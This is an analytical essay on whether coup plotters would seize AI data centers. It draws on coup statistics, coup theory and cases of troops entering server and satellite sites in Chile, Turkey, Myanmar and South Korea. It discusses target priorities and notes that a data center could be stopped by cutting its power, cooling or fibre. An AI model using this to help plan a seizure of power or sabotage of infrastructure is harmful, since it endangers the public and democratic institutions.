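# Seizing data centers in a coup

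## What a coup is and what a data center does

A coup d'état is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government by force or the threat of force. Plotters have traditionally sent troops to the palace, the barracks, the broadcaster and, in some countries, the oil installations. An AI data center is a building full of specialised computers that run artificial intelligence systems. If these systems take over more of the work of officials, analysts and soldiers, plotters could target data centers too. Hardly anyone has studied that possibility directly. The available material consists of research on coups, a small number of cases in which armed men entered server rooms, and many forecasts about AI.

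### What counts as a coup

The most widely used list of coups comes from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. When they introduced it in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), they complained that the literature didn't discuss what sets a coup apart from other attacks on a regime. They define a coup as an illegal, open act by the military or another elite inside the state against the sitting chief executive.

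A coup differs from a revolution, a civil war or a foreign attack in who acts and against whom. In a revolution, the pressure comes from a mass movement outside the state, as when street demonstrations drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011. A civil war is a sustained armed conflict between organised sides, such as the one Syrian rebels were finishing when they took Damascus in December 2024. In a foreign attack, the attackers are another country's military, as when United States forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. These categories can overlap. In April 2023, a Sudanese state paramilitary force attacked government sites in what looked like a grab for power, and the fighting turned into a civil war.

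Mutinies are harder to tell apart from coups, because soldiers carry out both. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, distinguish the two by motive. Mutineers typically rise against their senior officers, while coup plotters want to take political power. But motives often become known late. After soldiers attacked sites across Niger's capital in August 2026, the government spoke of a breach of discipline, and outsiders didn't know what the soldiers had wanted. Powell and Thyne tentatively listed the attack as a coup attempt.

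A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader to stay in office or to strip other branches of government of their powers. Peru's president tried one in December 2022 by dissolving Congress, and South Korea's tried one in December 2024 by declaring martial law. Both failed within hours. Self-coups fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition because the chief executive is the perpetrator, not the victim. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* nevertheless argues for studying the two together, since both are unconstitutional ways of gaining or keeping power. Guinea-Bissau is a case where they may overlap. Soldiers overthrew President Umaro Sissoco Embaló on 26 November 2025, the day before provisional election results were due. According to Africanews' *Bissau : les élections présidentielle et législatives fixées à novembre 2028* (2026), several observers suspected that Embaló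 had helped to arrange his own overthrow to stop a count that he seemed to be losing.

### The record since 1950

Research groups differ over which events to include, and they agree fairly well on the outcome: about half of all attempts succeed.

| List | Years | Attempts, including successes | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950 to May 2024 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* | 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
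| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950 to 2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1950 to 2017 | 530 | 210 | 39.6% |

In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Qi (2024) calculated the Powell and Thyne totals from their data. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois has the longest list of the four and counts more kinds of events, including self-coups. It also records 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, which the table leaves out. The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, counts the smallest share of attempts as successes, about 40%. The counts differ partly because researchers define success differently. Powell and Thyne require the plotters, or people acting for them, to hold power for seven days. Albrecht and colleagues require ten, to allow for foreign reactions and domestic bargaining.

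A success rate of one half does not mean that any group of disgruntled colonels has an even chance. Plotters who expect to lose mostly stay at home, so the attempts on record are the ones that somebody thought worth the risk. Qi writes the decision as a bet. Let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the value of winning and *C* the cost of failing. An attempt pays when

$$p \times B > (1-p) \times C.$$

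Nobody can measure *B* or *C*, so Qi treats them as equal, which means plotters need a better than one-half chance of success, and points out that the actual success rate is almost exactly one half. I would not rely on that match. If *B* is twice *C*, the threshold drops to one third, and an average over past attempts is weak evidence of what each group of plotters believed beforehand. The inequality is still sound, and it will be useful later. The penalty for failing is certainly real. *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit* (Tognon, 2026) reports that after a coup failed in Benin on 7 December 2025, the authorities were still circulating a list of wanted suspects and offering a reward the following July.

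Coups used to be much more common. In Qi's count, the fifteen years with the most coup attempts all fall between 1958 and 1991. The peak was 18 attempts in 1966, and no year after 1991 had more than ten. By 2010, according to Powell and Thyne, scholars had largely stopped studying coups, even though almost three dozen had taken place in the previous decade.

A new run of coups followed between August 2020 and November 2025, when soldiers took power eleven times, ten of them in Africa. They did so twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and once each in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Guinea-Bissau's coup is the latest to succeed, as the later attempts in Benin and Niger both failed. On the first anniversary of the Guinea-Bissau coup, the junta postponed by two years, to November 2028, the elections that were to restore civilian rule. The recent coup counts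 may change because Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to their data.

Coup risk varies widely between countries. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, written by graduate students, reports that roughly half of countries have had at least one coup since 1950, and that over 90% of coups took place under non-democratic governments. Qi finds that military regimes make up 5.6% of country-years (one country observed for one year) and over 22% of coups. Bolivia has had the most attempts, with 23, followed by Argentina with 20 and Sudan with 17. None of these three countries holds much of the world's AI computing, the largest share of which is in the United States. The evidence about how plotters behave therefore comes mostly from countries without much AI computing, and may not hold for countries that have it.

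### How long a coup lasts

The attempted coup in Niger shows how quickly a coup can unfold. The first shots came at about one in the morning on 29 August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*. Mutinous soldiers targeted the presidential palace, the airport and its air base, and the national television station. The station was off the air for just over an hour and returned at around ten, according to Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026). By early evening, the presidential guard had retaken the air base with the help of Russian troops and drones. AP (2026) reported that the episode lasted nearly 24 hours, with a few hours of fighting, but could not confirm that the government had regained full control of the base.

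Meanwhile, some army units were on the road to the capital, and an analyst AP consulted could not tell which side they meant to help. Coup researchers pay close attention to fence-sitters, the commanders and officials who have not chosen a side when a coup begins and will join whichever side they expect to win. They usually far outnumber the plotters, which is why much of the research treats a coup as a problem of coordination among officers.

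Rulers prepare for this through coup-proofing, which is anything they do to make coups less likely to be tried or to succeed. Much of it involves money, such as higher military pay, bigger defence budgets and favours for powerful people. Another method is counterbalancing, which means keeping separate armed forces outside the regular army's command so that each can block the other. The presidential guard that saved Niger's junta is such a force, but its history also shows that a guard's commander can turn on the ruler. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, whom the guard rescued in 2026, had commanded it under the elected president before taking that president's place in the 2023 coup.

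Who the plotters are also affects their chances. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish coups led by elite officers, who belong to the ruling circle, from those led by combat officers, who do not. Combat officers led 286 of the 477 attempts in their data, but attempts by elite officers were much more likely to succeed. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou traces Niger's failed 2026 coup to junior officers and frontline soldiers who were bearing the losses of a war against jihadist insurgents and had little say in how their superiors fought it.

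Powell and Thyne record whether a coup attempt succeeded but not how long the fighting lasted, so the typical length of a coup has to be judged from individual cases. These suggest that coups are short. Turkish officers were defeated overnight on 15 and 16 July 2016, and Bolivian troops who broke into the presidential palace on 26 June 2024 withdrew the same day. Successful coups take slightly longer: two days in Mali in August 2020, and about three in Niger in 2023 and in Madagascar in October 2025. Zimbabwe's generals took a week in November 2017, most of it spent waiting for Robert Mugabe to resign.

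As a rule of thumb, a coup is decided within hours or a few days, and the winners spend another week or so securing their hold on power. Anything the plotters seize has to be useful to them within that time. A television transmitter is useful within minutes if somebody can operate it. A machine that takes two weeks to set up can't help them win the coup, although it may be valuable to whoever has won.

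### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center is one or more large halls filled with racks, which are metal cabinets somewhat taller than a person. The racks hold servers, and each server holds several accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Many accelerators descend from graphics processors first sold for video games. The computing power they provide is called compute. The largest sites have hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

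Most of the remaining equipment keeps the chips powered, cool and connected. Electricity usually arrives through the site's own substation, and a big AI site can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for the first minutes, and at many sites diesel generators then take over until the fuel runs out. Nearly all of the power turns into heat, which air, water or another coolant must carry away. If the cooling stops, the chips slow down and then switch off, often within minutes. Optical fibre links the chips to one another, so thousands can work on a single job, and other fibres link the building to outside networks. Someone who only wanted to stop the machines could therefore do it in several ways without knowing anything about AI.

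A data center has few staff for its size, perhaps a few dozen guards, electricians, cooling engineers and technicians who replace failed parts on each shift. The engineers who decide what the machines compute usually work somewhere else, often in another country. They rely on remote administration, which means using software and credentials to start, stop and assign machines from outside the building. A technician in the hall can pull out a cable but normally has no password for the work running on the server. Different companies may own the building, the chips and the AI system, and the users may belong to none of them.

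The chips run a model, which is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model, which takes thousands of chips and weeks or months for a leading model. Running the trained model to get answers or actions is called inference, and a single answer may take seconds. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Running a large AI model can take surprisingly few chips. A model with 400 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. (This size is an illustration, since the leading companies mostly keep the true sizes secret.) To run the model, an operator has to load it into the chips' memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes ten chips, plus a few more for working data, so one copy needs a server or two. Answering a whole ministry or army at once takes many copies,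 and serving a population of millions takes a large part of the data hall.

A coup can unfold overnight, which is too little time to train a leading model. But a model already being used for inference when the soldiers arrived could keep answering questions if the power stayed on and someone with the right credentials was willing to help.

### Two questions

In terms of Qi's bet, a data center is worth seizing if holding it makes the coup more likely to succeed or makes success more valuable. But troops are scarce in the opening hours, so plotters should leave it alone if the same soldiers would be more useful at the palace. In Niamey, the attackers went for the palace, the airport and the television station, and none of the news reports mentions a data center.

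Rulers might also guard data centers as they guard palaces and barracks. They can lower the plotters' chances by posting troops at a site, keeping the credentials out of reach or spreading the machines over several places. They may do this before any plotter shows an interest, since they spend on protection according to what they fear. But guards can themselves carry out a coup, as Niger's presidential guard did against the elected president in 2023. If a ruler stations a loyal unit at the nation's largest data center, the unit's commander becomes the officer who could most easily seize it.

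## Why coup plotters seize particular places

Seizing a place can help plotters in four ways. It can show visibly that they are winning (signal), take a tool away from the other side (denial), give the plotters a working tool (use), or give the winners a source of wealth (prize). In Qi's bet, signal, denial and use raise *p*, the chance of success, while a prize raises *B*, the value of winning.

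### An example of each

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of his 1968 handbook, describes a building that was seized purely as a signal. The officers who overthrew Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966 fought their way into his residence, Flagstaff House, because people in Accra associated it with power. Nkrumah wasn't there, and the building held no important equipment.

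Luttwak illustrates denial with a failed uprising. In July 1918 the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a Russian party, rose against the Bolsheviks in Moscow. They arrested the head of the secret police and took the telegraph office, but not the telephone office. While they sent cables all over Russia asking for support, Lenin telephoned for troops and crushed them.

A place is useful only if its equipment works well enough. When the king of Greece attempted a counter-coup against the ruling officers in late 1967, Radio Larissa broadcast his messages with a weak transmitter on an unusual wavelength. Only a fraction of the population heard them, and Luttwak considers this one of the causes of his defeat.

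The usual prize is the central bank, and in some countries oil. Luttwak remarks that new rulers have sometimes taken the national bank's foreign reserves for themselves, and he thinks corruption causes coups by making the rewards so large. Plotters can wait until the fighting is over to collect a prize, and they may have to. The Bolsheviks occupied the State Bank in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, at the start of their coup in 1917, but the staff refused to pay out. The Bolsheviks needed weeks and armed men to get money from the vaults.

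### Battle, election or coordination game

How much each function matters depends on what decides a coup. Luttwak treats a coup mainly as a battle, which the side with better secrecy, speed and intelligence should win. Others compare it to an election, in which each side tries to convince officers that its cause is right. The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects both views in *Seizing Power* (2014). He collected data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He also closely examined seven cases in Ghana and the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991.

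*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), summarises Singh's objection to the battle view. Both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the side that sees itself losing usually surrenders or flees. Singh's interviews also count against the election view, because most of the Ghanaian officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed the likely winner to protect themselves and their soldiers. Singh also reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that coups were no less likely to succeed against governments that were probably popular, such as democracies and those with fast economic growth.

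Singh instead describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", a definition Good Authority quotes from his book. Plotters win by "making a fact", which means persuading the rest of the army that they have already won. If enough officers believe it and fall into line, it becomes true. Singh therefore cares about what plotters say on the air as well as whether they get there. He argues that they should announce that the army is with them rather than spend the broadcast on their grievances.

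The same mechanism worked against the Soviet plotters who tried to oust Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991. They had far more force than their opponents, but Boris Yeltsin's camp spread the story that they were feeble old generals whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and they called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

Singh divides armies into a top command, middle ranks and lower ranks, and finds that plotters succeed more often the higher their rank. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar advantage for elite officers in their data. Singh attributes the advantage to generals' connections and authority, which let them control what other officers hear. Generals may therefore hardly need to storm anything. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, the Thai army used no tanks when it took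 power in May 2014. Captains and majors have to reach officers who don't know them, so they have more use for a transmitter. However, Mitchell Sutton (2016), in a review of Singh's book that is also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that generals may also command more firepower. If so, the link between rank and success fits the view of coups as battles just as well.

Orbach concludes from two counterexamples that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. In Berlin in July 1944, the officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. The claim influenced many officers until the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre while senior generals wavered, until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing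 Seizing Power*, adds a counterexample from Singh's own book. In Ghana in 1967, loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters even though the plotters had gained control of the messaging.

The German and Japanese cases seem compatible with a coordination game, since Hitler's survival and the emperor's order both changed what officers expected one another to do. But the cases also show that plotters' broadcasts work only if listeners find them believable, which depends on loyalties that existed before the coup.

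### One commander's decision

A simple calculation shows why public events count for so much. Take a fence-sitter, say a brigade commander who learns at three in the morning that troops have surrounded the palace. Let *q* be the chance of success he gives the plotters. If he joins them and they win, he gains *G*. If he joins them and they lose, he loses *L*. Staying in barracks brings him nothing either way. Joining pays when

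$$q \times G > (1-q) \times L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The bystander's bet has the same form as Qi's. If winning would bring a promotion and losing would bring prison, *L* is larger than *G*. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so he joins only if he thinks the plotters have a better than 75% chance of succeeding.

If the officer would face the same stakes fighting for the government, he fights for it only when *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 25%. When *q* is between 25% and 75%, he does best to wait. Officers who are waiting may look like the army units on the road to Niamey in 2026, when nobody could tell which side they were on.

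If a hundred commanders all put *q* at 0.6, none of them acts. The plotters could telephone them one at a time, but at ten minutes a call this would take almost 17 hours, longer than some coups last. An officer they had won over would still not know what the other ninety-nine would do.

A broadcast reaches all hundred commanders at the same time, and each knows that the others are probably listening too. If the announcement alone raises everyone's *q* to 0.7, each commander can infer that his colleagues have also become more willing to join. That makes success even more likely, and may push everyone's *q* above 0.75. A government broadcast can lower *q* in the same way, as the news that Hitler was alive did in 1944.

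Occupying a data center would do very little to signal that the plotters had taken power. Many data centers look like warehouses, few officers could say where the nearest one is, and nobody on the street can see the soldiers inside. The plotters could announce on television that they held the site, but then their control of the television station would be the signal. They could also switch the machines off, and everyone whose phone or bank stopped working would notice, but the outage wouldn't show who caused it. Governments also cut communications in a crisis, so a commander might take the silence as a sign that the president was still in charge. A tank in the main square is a clearer signal and easier to arrange. This might change if the public came to associate a particular computing site with political power, as people in Accra did with Flagstaff House.

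### Technical services before ministries

In *Coup d'Etat* (1931), the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte argued that the Bolsheviks won in October 1917 because they targeted Petrograd's technical services instead of its ministries. In his account, Trotsky had a picked force of workers, sailors and Latvian soldiers rehearse in the city center for ten days. They moved unarmed, in daylight and in groups of three or four, around the telephone and telegraph exchanges, the railway stations and the head offices of the technical services. Malaparte has Trotsky call insurrection an engine that only technical experts can start or stop. Malaparte believed the method would work almost anywhere, whatever the plotters' politics. Of the older writing on coups, his book comes closest to an argument for seizing data centers.

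Malaparte's account is weak as history. He wrote his chapters as dramatic dialogues, and Trotsky, the supposed inventor of the method, called him a "fascist theoretician". In Tikhanov Library's *Wolfgang Kapp*, an extract on a failed German coup, Malaparte mentions the rival explanation that the Bolsheviks won because of Russia's peculiar condition in 1917 and the blunders of Alexander Kerensky, who led the government. He thought revolutionaries elsewhere in Europe were wrong to believe this explanation.

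*October and the World* discusses the work of the historian Marc Ferro, who also looked beyond the plotters' technique. He saw the revolution as coming from below, though constrained by the harsh conditions in Russia. Malaparte's own account tends to support his critics, since his small groups pass unnoticed among crowds of deserters and through government offices in chaos. A few hundred men at the telephone exchange may be enough to finish off a government whose army has already stopped obeying it, but that doesn't show that they could bring down one whose army still obeys.

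Luttwak's target list is more cautious. He would first arrest the people who can order force against the coup, chiefly the interior and defence ministers, the leaders of any party militia, and the prime minister or whoever else coordinates them. He then lists physical targets in the order below. The last column applies this section's four functions to his list.

| Target | What Luttwak would do | Function |
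|---|---|---|
| Mass media | Hold the station most closely associated with the government and disable the others | Use, denial |
| Telecommunications | Break in briefly, sabotage and leave | Denial |
| Roads into the capital | Set up roadblocks | Denial |
| Main squares and junctions | Hold a few strong positions | Signal, denial |
| Airports and railways | Obstruct the runway or break the line | Denial |
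| Public buildings | Occupy headquarters and one or two symbolic buildings, in some cases late in the coup | Signal |

Plotters seize most of their targets to deny them to the government, which takes few people. A few vehicles parked on a runway, with a small team to stop anyone moving them, can close an airport. One cooperative technician can silence a radio station that would otherwise require a full assault. Using a place takes more people. The government knows where its main station is and will try to retake it, so plotters who want to broadcast from it need a strong team there, plus their own technicians in case the staff refuse to help.

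By this reasoning, plotters who feared the government's computers would cut the power or recruit an engineer rather than keep a company of infantry at the site. Soldiers in Myanmar entered internet companies' server rooms in 2021 for a similar purpose.

### Why soldiers still go to the television station

In his 2016 preface, Luttwak writes that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even very small countries may now have a dozen broadcasters and social media have made broadcasting less important. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since by his own count Haiti already had eighteen stations in 1967. In the main text of the same edition, he still calls control of the mass media the plotters' most important weapon for establishing their authority. The two statements can both be right, because one station no longer gives plotters a monopoly,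 but people still associate the official channel with whoever is governing.

Coup plotters have continued to target state broadcasters. Pew Research Center (2017) listed the army's control of state broadcasting among the signs that a coup was under way in Zimbabwe. In Mali in August 2020, soldiers had the captured president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, read his resignation on national television. The soldiers whose coup failed in Benin in December 2025 announced their takeover on state television. Eight months later, the Niamey mutineers attacked the state television station in that city.

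Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows that seizing a broadcasting station is much less useful when the other side can also be heard. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster and put out their announcement, much as Singh would have advised. But they had not caught President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who made a video call that the private channel CNN Türk broadcast live. He urged people to gather in public squares and at airports, and thousands did. Soldiers also got into CNN Türk that night, but the plotters failed to keep the president off the air. Orbach concludes that neither side can silence the other in a modern country, so each has to compete to be believed while its rival is still talking.

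### What the statistics say about targets

If controlling information matters this much, plotters should do worse where the government already controls the media tightly. Tanja Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, tested this on 213 coup attempts by soldiers in autocracies between 1965 and 2010, of which 103 succeeded. She scored media control by how hard each government had tried to censor print and broadcasting the year before. Soldiers choose when to attempt a coup, so the attempts are not a random sample. To account for this, her model first estimates whether soldiers attempt a coup in a given country and year, and then whether the attempt succeeds.

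Heavier censorship went with fewer coup attempts and fewer successes. In her fullest model, the coefficient for success is −0.20 across all coups, −0.39 for those meant to replace the whole ruling group, and practically zero for those meant to replace only the leader. For an attempt that would otherwise have an even chance of success, a censorship score one point higher corresponds to a chance of about 42% for coups in general and about 35% for those aimed at the whole ruling group. These percentages are rough because the conversion from coefficients ignores the link between the model's two stages.

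Her explanation for the gap resembles Singh's point about rank. Members of the ruling circle who only want a new leader can arrange this with colleagues they already know, but outsiders have to win over strangers, which requires access to broadcasting. Singh suspected that a state monopoly over broadcasting would help plotters, because seizing one broadcaster would give them control of all broadcasting, but her results suggest the opposite.

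The study is only indirect evidence about seizing broadcasting stations, because Eschenauer-Engler measured censorship before the coup, not whether plotters seized a station during it. A government that censors well may also be good at spying on its officers, which would stop coups for a different reason. The result for the success of coups against the whole ruling group also loses statistical significance when she replaces the censorship score with a measure of how often the media criticise the government.

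The clearest figures concern the capture of the country's leader, and come from data on 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. After allowing for the plotters' rank, the economy and other conditions, plotters who caught the leader had an estimated chance of success of about 84%, compared with 25% for those who did not. A presidential guard lowers the estimated chance of capture from about 56% to 28%. Similar estimates for airports, broadcasters or telephone exchanges would require new data on what happened during each attempt.

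The gap between 25% and 84% probably exaggerates what a raid on the palace achieves. The data count a leader as captured if the capture happened at any point during the attempt, which can include leaders whose protectors gave up because the coup had already been won. Even so, the figures suggest that plotters who are short of troops should prioritize capturing the leader over seizing a data center.

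A coup can fail if the plotters seize key buildings but don't capture the leader, as happened in South Vietnam in November 1960. Rebel officers in Saigon seized the broadcasting stations, occupied the army headquarters and closed the airport, but the presidential guard kept them out of the palace. From there, President Ngo Dinh Diem's circle called for help from two divisions outside the city, which surrounded the rebels and ended the coup.

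## Data centers and servers that coup forces have already seized

Armed men entered computer rooms, satellite stations or telecom data centers during or just after coups in Chile in 1973, Turkey in 2016, Myanmar in 2021, South Korea in 2024 and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. These incidents are the nearest precedents for seizing an AI data center, though none of the sites was one. Detailed accounts describe what the men did inside most of the sites.

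### Chile, 1973

By late 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over companies faster than it could learn to manage them. It asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. *Project Cybersyn*, an article by the historian Eden Medina adapted from her 2011 book, describes the system that Beer and a Chilean team built. State factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, a typewriter-like machine that sends text over a communications line. A mainframe program then checked them for early signs of trouble. The national computer agency owned four mainframes but could spare Beer time on only one.

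Beer wanted officials and factory workers to discuss the results together in an operations room. The room was a hexagon with seven white fibreglass chairs, and buttons on the armrests changed the charts on the walls. But designers drew the charts by hand, according to Radio Ambulante's *The Room That Was A Brain* (2019), and somebody had to crawl behind a wall to load new slides, according to 99% Invisible's radio documentary *Project Cybersyn*. The team finished the room but had hardly begun to use it before the coup.

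The telex network was far more useful. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, hoping to prepare the way for a coup, the government used the network to find out which roads were open and where fuel and trucks were needed. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina credits it with helping the government survive the strike. The government used it again to track trucks during a second strike in August 1973, but opponents still attacked them.

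Anyone planning to overthrow Allende therefore had a reason to cut the telex lines. The operations room was a less obvious target, but Allende seems to have thought it could help him. A few days before the coup, he asked to have it moved into the presidential palace. Medina doesn't know why, and suggests that Allende may have been willing to try anything by then. The move never happened. On 11 September the air force fired rockets at the palace, and Allende was dead by two in the afternoon.

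Soldiers later found the operations room in an ordinary office building in central Santiago. According to 99% Invisible, they didn't understand what it was. 99% Invisible also repeats a story that one of them stabbed the screens with a knife. Americas Quarterly says more cautiously that, according to "some accounts", the room was destroyed in the following days. Military agents questioned the project's staff, and the junta held Fernando Flores, the engineer who had first written to Beer, in a prison camp until 1976.

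The plotters had already won, so the room did not help them take power, but the junta could still have used the system to govern. According to the New Statesman, some of the project's allies urged it to do so, while others feared what a dictatorship might do with the system. The junta dismantled it, even though people offered to keep it going. The new rulers favoured free markets and had little use for a system designed to help the state run factories.

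### Turkey, 2016

Türksat, Turkey's state-run satellite operator, has its main site at Gölbaşı, outside Ankara. A television station sends its signal to a satellite from a ground station called an uplink, and the satellite relays the signal to dishes across the country. The fullest account of the night of 15 July comes from Türksat's general manager, Cenk Şen, and his colleagues, who testified to a parliamentary inquiry five months later. The parliament published the transcript (TBMM 2016). They were describing their company's proudest moment to a friendly audience, but they gave times and details that others could check.

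At 00:13, plotters occupying the state broadcaster, TRT, had their declaration read on air. TRT ran its own uplink, so Türksat's staff couldn't stop sending the signal themselves. They considered drowning it out with a stronger one, decided this would take too long, and after about ten minutes cut TRT off at the satellite. They kept relaying the other channels, which were carrying President Erdoğan's appeal to the public.

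Two helicopters arrived at 00:47. One fired on the main gate while the other landed about fourteen men. Ten of them took the gate and four took the uplink station, where they collected the employees' phones and told them to take every channel except TRT off the air. The soldiers did not know that Türksat had already cut TRT.

An employee then switched off the feed to the wall of screens where staff monitor the channels, and told the soldiers that the broadcasts had stopped. This worked until a soldier went next door and turned on a television that didn't use that feed.

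The soldiers were expecting their own technicians and had not counted on the staff's help. Employees overheard them on the phone asking why the technical team was late. At around two in the morning, police outside the site had stopped four civilians in an old rented car. The four said that friends had called them in to help, but they couldn't produce Türksat passes, and the police arrested them. Türksat's legal adviser told the inquiry that all four were electronics or computer engineers with the skills to cut the broadcasts.

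Because no technicians were coming, the soldiers announced that aircraft would bomb the site instead. Four bombs fell between 03:12 and 03:18. One landed near the transformers, probably because the attackers wanted to cut the power. The bombs mostly damaged antennas that television did not depend on, and Türksat kept spares running for its vital equipment. All the television channels were working by 10:00, and Türksat's other communications services by noon.

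The plotters who took over Türksat had killed two employees and gained nothing by the time the coup collapsed. In October 2017 an Ankara court gave eight former soldiers and five civilians aggravated life sentences, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *13 get heavy sentences over TÜRKSAT takeover* (2017). Four other suspects were still at large.

Accounts differ on how many engineers there were and when they arrived. Daily Sabah's *FETÖ-linked technicians tried to cut satellite TV during coup attempt* (2016) also describes four technicians, whom the plotters called in after the soldiers had failed to cut the broadcasts themselves. Daily Sabah's *FETÖ's engineers who helped pro-coup troops stand trial* (2017) describes five, who accompanied the troops. Daily Sabah is a pro-government paper, and FETÖ is the government's name for the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which it blames for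 the coup. Şen's version is more persuasive about the timing, because the blank screens would not have fooled engineers who had arrived with the soldiers.

Şen also told the inquiry that the plotters had forgotten about Türksat until it took TRT off the air. This is harder to believe, because one of the engineers testified that people had approached him before the coup and offered him "a job with the military". Daily Sabah also reports that armed soldiers took five more engineers by helicopter and hijacked bus to TRT's Istanbul offices and to Digitürk, a satellite television company, and that these engineers later confessed that their job was to cut broadcasts. So the plotters had probably thought about technical help beforehand, even if they organised it badly.

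At 10:17 p.m., early in the coup, a busload of soldiers also stormed a building of Türk Telekom, which maintains the country's internet infrastructure. Daily Sabah (2018) reports that they disarmed the guards, threatened to shoot anyone who left and held some employees for hours. According to the paper, they planned to cut communications. If so, that plan failed too, since Erdoğan still made his video call about two hours later.

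### Myanmar, 2021

On 1 February 2021, as Myanmar's army was arresting the country's elected leaders, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and slashed internet cables. The main account is Inquirer News' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021), a Reuters investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people, who all stayed anonymous for fear of the junta. Employees at three firms showed the reporters photographs of the severed cables. At one data center where the staff resisted, soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to frighten them.

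Reuters' sources said the raids happened at midnight, while Human Rights Myanmar's *How the military blocked independent media during the 2025-6 elections* (2026) reports that soldiers forced their way into telecom offices, television stations and radio stations at three in the morning. Both times may be right, for different buildings. According to The Japan Times, the soldiers carried rifles and wire cutters, ordered technicians to switch off the internet, and then cut wires without knowing what they did.

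The soldiers could cut cables at random without engineers and without trusting the staff. Random cutting also does more damage than intended, because a government and its banks use the same networks as everyone else. Most of the internet was back within hours, but by then the army had succeeded on the first night of the coup. It soon moved to methods that required no break-ins. Within days it had given telecom firms secret lists of activists', opponents' and human rights lawyers' phone numbers to block. It had the firms block Facebook on 3 February, and Twitter and Instagram on 5 February.

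The next day the ministry told all mobile operators to shut down their data networks. *Myanmar*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, cites measurements by the monitoring organisation NetBlocks showing that connectivity fell to 54% of its normal level by 10 a.m. and 16% by 2 p.m. Telenor, a Norwegian-owned operator with 18 million customers in a country of 54 million, said it would comply to meet its obligations under local law and protect its employees.

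According to Reuters' sources, the junta threatened to revoke the licences of Telenor and Ooredoo, a Qatari operator, when their executives protested. An industry source told the reporters that everyone knew soldiers could "just come in with guns and cut the wires" if a company refused. The February raids therefore made the junta's later threats believable, even after the cables had been repaired.

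In late April the junta began telling operators to unblock selected services, starting with local banks' apps. It also used the phone system to watch people. Months before the coup, ministry officials with army backgrounds had ordered telecom and internet firms to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls, read messages and track users without the firms' help. After the coup, two sources at firms told Reuters that military and intelligence agencies were tracing SIM cards and intercepting some calls. Reuters couldn't establish how widely the equipment was in use.

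The coup in Myanmar succeeded, and websites remained blocked for years after the emergency ended. Human Rights Myanmar analyzed 198,000 network measurements from January 2025 to January 2026, a period that included the elections the junta held to complete its takeover. Blocking stopped 79% of attempts to open the websites of large independent media before the election campaign and 93% during it. Telecom companies, most of them private, did the blocking for the military.

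### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a self-coup on the night of 3 December 2024. Minutes later, troops were inside the National Election Commission at Gwacheon, near Seoul, and almost immediately targeted its servers.

Asia Business Daily describes security-camera footage that opposition lawmakers had studied. Ten soldiers armed with pistols came in, and six went straight to the computer room. The lawmakers said soldiers first entered the room at 10:31 p.m., four minutes after the declaration and two minutes earlier than the commission had reported. Three or four of the men stayed for about half an hour, making phone calls. At 10:43 and 10:45 they photographed the server for the voter list, a storage server and a rack of security equipment.

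The whole operation was much larger. Asia Business Daily's *297 Martial Law Troops 'Seize Election Commission'* cites the commission's own figures, which put 297 troops at its sites, compared with 280 at the National Assembly. Of the 297, 120 were at Gwacheon, 47 at an office in Seoul's Gwanak district and 130 at a training institute in Suwon. At Gwacheon, the first ten took the phones of the five employees on night duty. About a hundred others mostly stood guard in the lobby, and troops occupied the building for about three hours and twenty minutes.

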